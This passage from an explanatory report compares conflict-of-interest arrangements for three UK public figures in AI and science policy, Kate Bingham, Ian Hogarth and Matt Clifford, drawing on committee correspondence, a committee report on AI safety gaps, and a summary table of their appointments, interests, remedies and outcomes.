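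A second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, had asked for more. In its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Reynolds on 7 September whether the government would publish its assessments and advice, whether officials had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public, and whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies. He called it disappointing that the ministry had not told his committee about the resignation.

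The same committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its next big report on AI on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. None of the ten is about the private interests of the people who run public AI bodies. The two subjects are connected because officials with stronger powers over AI companies would make more decisions worth influencing.

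### How the three cases differ

The main difference is that Bingham and Hogarth came from investment into public office, while Clifford took a company job when he already held a public post. Investors entering office can end their financial interest in a company by selling their shares, but an employee has to give up the job. Anthropic was paying Clifford to advance its interests with governments, so his conflict would have continued for as long as he held both posts, even if he had owned no shares.

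Hogarth's work at Plural falls between the two. He has continuing duties to the fund and its investors, as an employee does to a company, and selling his Anthropic shares did not end them. But Plural backs many businesses and is not known to have owned a frontier model developer, while Clifford worked for one of the most important companies in the field. Recusal is more practical for Hogarth than for Clifford because fewer of the institute's decisions directly affect his fund.

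| | Kate Bingham | Ian Hogarth | Matt Clifford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the post | Chosen by the prime minister without open competition, May 2020 | Direct ministerial appointment, June 2023 | Chair of ARIA from July 2022; direct appointment as AI adviser, January 2025 |
| Interests | Partner in a life-sciences venture firm | Shares in AI companies, including Anthropic; partner at Plural | As adviser, shares in dozens of start-ups and a venture business; at ARIA, a job at Anthropic |
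| Remedy or limit | Post of about six months | Sale of some shares at June 2023 values; recusal from some decisions | As adviser, a freeze on AI investments and the sale of Faculty shares; at ARIA, recusal, then resignation |
| What was published, and when | Her position at the firm, on appointment | Types of shares to be sold, June 2023; named companies and main terms, October 2024 | Shareholdings, October 2024; full advisory terms, by February 2025; ARIA measures, September 2026 |
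| Outcome | Left at the end of 2020, after vaccinations had begun | Still chair in late 2026 | Left the advisory post in July 2025; announced his resignation from ARIA five days after the Anthropic job became public |
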